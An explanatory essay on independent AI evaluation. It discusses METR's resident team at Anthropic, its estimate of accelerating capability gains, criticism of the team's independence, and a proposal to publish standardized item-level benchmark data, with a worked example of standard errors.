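A resident evaluator can see models and data that outsiders can't. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with access similar to an employee's. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. Anthropic kept the right to demand redactions in preset categories such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

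The team's main study appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free tokens. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

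When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Better access to Anthropic alone can't show which explanation is right. It would also help to know how the other companies obtained their scores and trained for the tests, but a team inside one company can't learn that.

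Outsiders can't fully check the work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

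Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such an evaluator can't be a meaningful check, saying that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. As evidence of weak independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure of connections that would require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre shared with some of them.

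METR has at least shown that it will disagree with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but METR, unlike those examiners, is there at Anthropic's invitation rather than by law.

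Several residents could make companies comparable if they all used the same protocol. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible starting point. It proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures. Other companies would have to count AI-performed research in the same way, so this alternative would soon need a shared reference too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

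### A minimum published record

No matter who runs the tests, outsiders could compare many more results if evaluators published the data they already collect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions, points out that every benchmark run produces a record of each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators then average the scores and usually discard the rest. The paper proposes releasing the full record in a standard format whenever law and ethics allow.

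To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Its format keeps the original item separate from the text the model received, so a reader can see whether two evaluators worded a question differently. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset, and collecting the records after the fact has taken a lot of conversion work.

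Readers need the models' scores on each item, not just their averages, to work out the standard error of one model's lead over another. For example, two models might score 71 and 64 per cent on the same 100 items. If the first model solves 12 items that the second misses, and the second solves 5 that the first misses, the standard error of the seven-point lead is 4.1 points. If those numbers are 25 and 18, the averages are the same but the standard error is 6.5 points.

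The paper's proposal covers most of what the comparisons in earlier sections required. The table adds token counts, which help with differences in budget, and the scores of older models, which help with linking.

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, precision and filters | Check which system the evaluator tested |
| Version of the test suite, with a permanent label for each item | Match items between laboratories |
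| Full prompts, scaffold, tools and token budget | Find differences in conditions, or repeat the run |
| Every response, with the tokens used | Regrade the answers and estimate scores at smaller budgets |
| The grader, and the score for every attempt at every item | Calculate uncertainty and look for faulty items |
| Results for several older models under the same conditions | Link the test to earlier ones |

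Publishing the items would speed up contamination. For a secret test, the keeper could release labels, scores and token counts and hold back the questions and answers. The keeper could also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file of items. When the keeper retires the test and releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed an item in the meantime.

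Unreleased models need a similar compromise, since their responses may reveal what a company wants to keep from competitors. A resident evaluator could inspect the full record inside the company and publish only the item scores and conditions. Readers would have to trust the evaluator about the responses, but they could recalculate everything else.
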